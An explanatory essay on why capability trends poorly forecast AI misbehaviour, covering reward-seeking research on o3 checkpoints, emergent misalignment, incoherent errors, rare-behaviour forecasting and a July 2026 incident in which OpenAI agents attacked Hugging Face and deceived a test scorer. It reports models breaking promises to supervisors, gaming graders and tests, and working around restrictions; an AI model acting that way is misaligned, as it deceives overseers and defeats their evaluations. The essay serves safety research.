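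A trend line can help developers decide when to run these tests. Suppose a developer uses the past trend in cyber scores to predict when its models will reach a dangerous level, and schedules thorough testing and stronger safeguards for six months before that date. A model seven months ahead of trend would reach that level a month before testing began. A model 13 months ahead, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview, would reach it seven months before testing began. Developers can reduce the risk of testing too late by testing every substantially larger or newly trained model, whatever date the trend predicts.

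## From ability to behaviour

A model's score on AISI's hacking tests does not measure how often it would break into something unasked during ordinary work. A forecaster also needs to know the model's propensity for such break-ins and how much people use it.

### Expected incidents

Four quantities determine how many incidents to expect:

expected incidents = runs × o × a × q

Here o is the share of runs that offer an opportunity for the behaviour, a is the share of those opportunities in which the model can carry it out, and q is the share of the opportunities in which it can that it does. The table uses invented numbers for a million runs that each offer an opportunity.

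| | Ability (a) | Propensity (q) | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity falls: older model | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Propensity falls: newer model | 0.8 | 1 in a million | 0.8 |
| Propensity rises: older model | 0.2 | 1 in a million | 0.2 |
| Propensity rises: newer model | 0.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 80 |

Ability quadruples in both cases, so a chart of ability would look the same. Incidents fall by 96 per cent in the first case and rise 400-fold in the second.

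Ability is also capped at a 100 per cent success rate, so if a model already succeeds at 20 per cent of its opportunities, further progress in ability can raise the number of incidents at most fivefold. Propensity and the number of runs can each change by a factor of thousands. If people use the better-behaved newer model 100 times as much as the older one, its expected number of incidents is 80 instead of 0.8, which is four times the older model's 20.

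Propensity also depends on the circumstances. A model might cheat on one in 1,000 of the tasks it cannot finish honestly, and never on others. If a tenth of its tasks are of that kind, its average rate is one in 10,000. A tester who uses only tasks the model can finish honestly will find no cheating, while a customer who assigns only tasks it cannot will see ten times the average rate.

### Safety scores and general ability

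An ability trend could still forecast behaviour if the two consistently moved together, but early research found some cases where they moved in opposite directions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people.

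McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) then ran a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* describes the eleven winning entries. In one, the instructions ask for a well-known saying with a changed ending, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. But when Jason Wei and co-authors tried the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute, only four still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell with size and then recovered, so extending the original downward trends would have given wrong forecasts for most of the tasks.

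By 2024 the opposite problem was more common. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models, and found that many of the benchmarks correlate highly with both capability and training compute. TruthfulQA had become one of these. The title refers to the risk that a developer will present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

An ability trend can forecast scores on exams that ask a model to pick the truthful or ethical answer, because picking it takes knowledge and more knowledgeable models usually do better. But the same model might act differently in the middle of a long task. These exams also measure typical answers, so a test with a thousand questions is unlikely to detect something that a model does once in a million runs.

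Like the general factor in benchmark scores, the correlation may partly reflect release dates, because developers improved their safety training while models became more capable. If a developer released a more capable model without that training, the correlation would predict its behaviour poorly.

### Reward-seeking in one training run

Reinforcement learning may change a model's behaviour while raising its ability. During training, a program called the grader scores the model's attempts. The model may learn to do what its developer intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

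Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its users. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then write code in different styles, each matching what its own grader rewards.

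The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early experiments, when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that copied the grader's style could therefore have been trying to please the user.

The researchers applied the method to saved copies (checkpoints) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to build capability and included no safety training, so the results do not directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

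| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. At 87 per cent the odds of breaking the promise are 87 to 13, or 6.7, and at 9 per cent they are 9 to 91, or 0.099, so the first is about 68 times the second. Højmark and colleagues report the logarithm of this ratio, which makes it easier to compare behaviours that start from very different rates.

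The late checkpoint's ability was essentially the same under both sets of documents, but it broke the promise nearly ten times as often under one set as under the other, so no single figure could describe its propensity to do so. A forecaster would need to know what the model has learned about its graders and how it will apply that when there is no grader.

Højmark and colleagues also tested three harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, at four points in the training run and on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, the models' preference changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that the change was specific to graders. But on two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was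 smaller and the evidence was mixed, and the researchers do not know why.

The trend also depends on the test. On tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of runs and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Those narrow ranges suggest little change between early and late training, while the promise test shows a large change. Open reasoning is also an incomplete measure, because a model can act on what it has learned about a grader without mentioning it.

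Reward-seeking varied greatly between models. For one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 2 points in Kimi K2.5. Training the models to cheat on tests raised these shifts to 86 and 15 points. The Kimi model that had learned to cheat was still less reward-seeking than the ordinary gpt-oss-120b.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's methods. The growth in o3 shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but researchers would need to measure more training runs to know whether it generally does.

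### Why training spreads some traits

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* assumes that training favours a pattern of reasoning to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. The paper calls a pattern a "motivation" if it favours actions expected to bring about a certain result, without claiming that the AI has anything like a human motive.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly selection can work. At first, a model reasons about its grader in 1 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Each round of training multiplies the odds of reasoning about the grader by the ratio of the success rates, 60/50 or 1.2. The model does so in about half of its attempts after 25 rounds and in 99 per cent after 50. But if the other attempts also reach a 60 per cent success rate after ten rounds,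 the advantage disappears and the share stays at about 6 per cent.

*Physics of RL* models this contest mathematically, with many training environments that each have their own kind of task. A trick that works in one environment may be useless in the next, so the AI has to learn a new trick for each. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them, and practice in one environment may carry over to the others. This leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the paper's simulations, even a very rare initial tendency to seek reward took over if the training was varied enough.

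The author warns readers not to take the details too seriously. For example, the model assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing for attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, which is probably unrealistic. Conversely, a commenter argued that if reasoning about the grader takes effort but adds little to ordinary skill, training may never favour it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts such arguments in measurable terms. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

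If that prediction holds, two developers could use the same amount of compute, reach similar benchmark scores and still produce models that behave differently, because one trained on a wider range of tasks. Neither training compute nor a capability index would show the difference. Training on more varied tasks also tends to make a model more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to do it. A forecaster who knew how varied the training was could predict whether reward-seeking would rise or fall, but not how often it would lead to an incident.

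### Changes in behaviour without new abilities

A small amount of training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model recommended, for example, that AI should rule over people.

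In the study's most informative comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. That copy did not give the hostile answers. Both copies had practised writing the same code, so a difference in skill cannot explain why one behaved so much worse. Their training differed in whether the code deceived the user.

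A trend line based on training compute cannot be used to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, because fine-tuning barely changes the total compute. A company that adapts a model for its own purposes may also fine-tune it after the developer has finished its tests. Fine-tuning can spread good behaviour as well as bad, depending on the examples.

More capable models could also fail in different ways from weaker ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like inconsistent blundering. They split the error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer,

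average squared error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 13, its average squared error is 9 and all of it is bias. If another model answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average squared error is also 9, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

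Across the tasks and models tested, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and acted. The effect of model size varied, but larger models were more incoherent in several experiments, so size alone seems unlikely to remove the problem. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a harmful goal.

That conclusion is reassuring about one danger and worrying about others, but incoherence measures a share of a model's error, not an amount. If a model's total error rises from 10 to 100 as people give it harder tasks, and the share due to bias falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the consistent part of its error still grows from 5 to 20. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives a different picture, describing current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that recognises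 the test cases. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly resembles a consistent drive to perform well in training and tests. The two accounts are compatible if most of a model's failures are unpredictable blunders and a smaller number come from pursuing a high score. The smaller group could matter more, because many copies of a model would err in the same direction.

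### An unexpected incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Cotra, who helped to investigate, had spent years forecasting AI and was following its abilities closely, but she was surprised by how many of the agents had cooperated and how far they had gone to deceive the test's automated scorer. Her surprise was mostly about the agents' conduct: their aims, willingness to help one another and efforts to hide what they had done.

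In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) argues that press coverage of the attack made the agents seem mysterious by leaving out the people who had trained them. He thinks the attack combined traits that developers had deliberately cultivated. They had worked for years to make models persist at tasks, write down their reasoning and divide work among several agents. An OpenAI job advertisement describes the aim as "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents.

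Breunig also quotes a safety post that OpenAI published a few days after the attack. According to the post, earlier models would stop when they met a restriction, while the newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around it. Persistence is partly an ability, because long tasks require it, and partly a propensity, because it determines what a model does when the permitted route fails. Progress on long tasks can therefore change how a model behaves. This makes the ability trend somewhat useful as a warning, since a developer that trains models for longer tasks should expect them to try more often to get past obstacles.

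Breunig's account explains the agents' persistence and cooperation better than it explains their cheating. A persistent agent could also keep looking for an honest solution and then report that it had found none. Whether it does so depends on other parts of its training. Anthropic has measured this with impossible coding tasks, on which the right response is to give up, and has changed its training to discourage models from gaming the tests. A forecaster who read what developers were training for might have foreseen persistent, cooperating agents, but would also have needed results from evaluations like Anthropic's, run on agents that could work together, to foresee cheating on this scale.

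### Ability as a limit on behaviour

Defenders of trend lines can fairly reply that ability is a precondition. If a is zero, there will be no incidents, however high the propensity. The expected number of incidents cannot exceed runs × o × a, the number expected if the model acted at every opportunity. With a million opportunities and an ability of one in 100,000, the limit is ten incidents. A developer can therefore use an ability trend to forecast when a behaviour will become possible, and prepare for it without knowing whether the model will ever do it.

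This argument is sound, but forecasters have to apply it to the right point on the ability curve. METR's usual horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success, and rare incidents can happen at a much lower chance. The curve fitted to GPT-5's results gives the model a 50 per cent chance at a task of 2 hours 17 minutes and a 1 per cent chance at a task about 281 times as long, or about 640 hours. In a million attempts, a 1 per cent chance would mean about 10,000 successes. A factor of 281 is just over eight doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecaster who waits for the 50 per cent horizon to reach a dangerous task length could be almost two and a half years late. The far end of the curve is too uncertain to make the exact delay reliable, but waiting for the 50 per cent horizon always makes the forecast too late, never too early.

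The limit will be too low if testers underestimate *a*, for example by giving the model too few tokens. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the instructions, some models recognised the conflict as a test and chose the answer they expected the evaluators to approve.

Ability also affects how much harm an incident does. A model that can work for only a few minutes before it loses track can do less damage in one incident than a model that can work for a week. If propensity stays constant and each incident becomes ten times as harmful, expected harm rises tenfold without any increase in the number of incidents. An ability trend is more useful for estimating how bad an incident could be than how many incidents there will be.

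### Forecasting rare behaviour from measured probabilities

A developer can instead measure the behaviour directly. This is simple for common behaviour, but any practical number of tests can miss rare behaviour. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A million runs at that rate would produce about a thousand incidents.

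*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model's response will show the behaviour, rather than counting incidents. Researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, even when it would take millions of responses to see that answer. For behaviour that can take many forms, they can estimate the probability by sampling many responses to the same query.

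Nearly all the risk usually comes from a few queries. If 999,999 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, together they add about 0.001 expected incidents. One more query with a 50 per cent chance adds 0.5, or 500 times as many. A small test will probably not include such a query, and its average would then leave out most of the risk. The forecast therefore uses the tail, the queries with the highest probabilities.

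The researchers convert each probability p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s falls in a straight line as s increases. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The researchers fit the line to the highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the highest score among many more queries.

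Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's chance of producing the behaviour. The table uses a factor of 0.7 and starts from a test of 1,000 queries in which p is one in a million.

| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
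| 10,000 | 9.7 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.8 | 1 in 870 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 | 1 in 110 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly not see the behaviour. According to the fitted line, however, a million queries would probably include at least one with nearly a 1 per cent chance of producing it.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind on behaviours that included giving dangerous chemical instructions and choosing actions that would give the model power. They found that the forecasts could predict such behaviours across up to a thousand times more queries than had been used to fit them.

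This too is an extrapolation from a fitted line. Unlike an ability trend, it is based on measurements of the behaviour itself, and a developer can check it within weeks by running more queries. However, its horizontal axis is the number of queries, so the forecast covers only wider use of the same model. It also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who searches for the worst query will find it much sooner than ordinary users would, and a company that gives a chatbot control of its computers creates situations that the test did not cover. Long agent runs are even harder to forecast, because the probability of the behaviour depends on hundreds of steps and on what other programs and agents do during the run.

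Each new model has to be measured again, because even a small amount of training can change the tail. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of behaviour in general "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". For that reason Apollo has made such tests its second priority, behind research into how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, shape behaviour. Developers can use the method of Jones and colleagues without waiting for that research to succeed, by repeating the measurement on each new model before release and after every round of fine-tuning.
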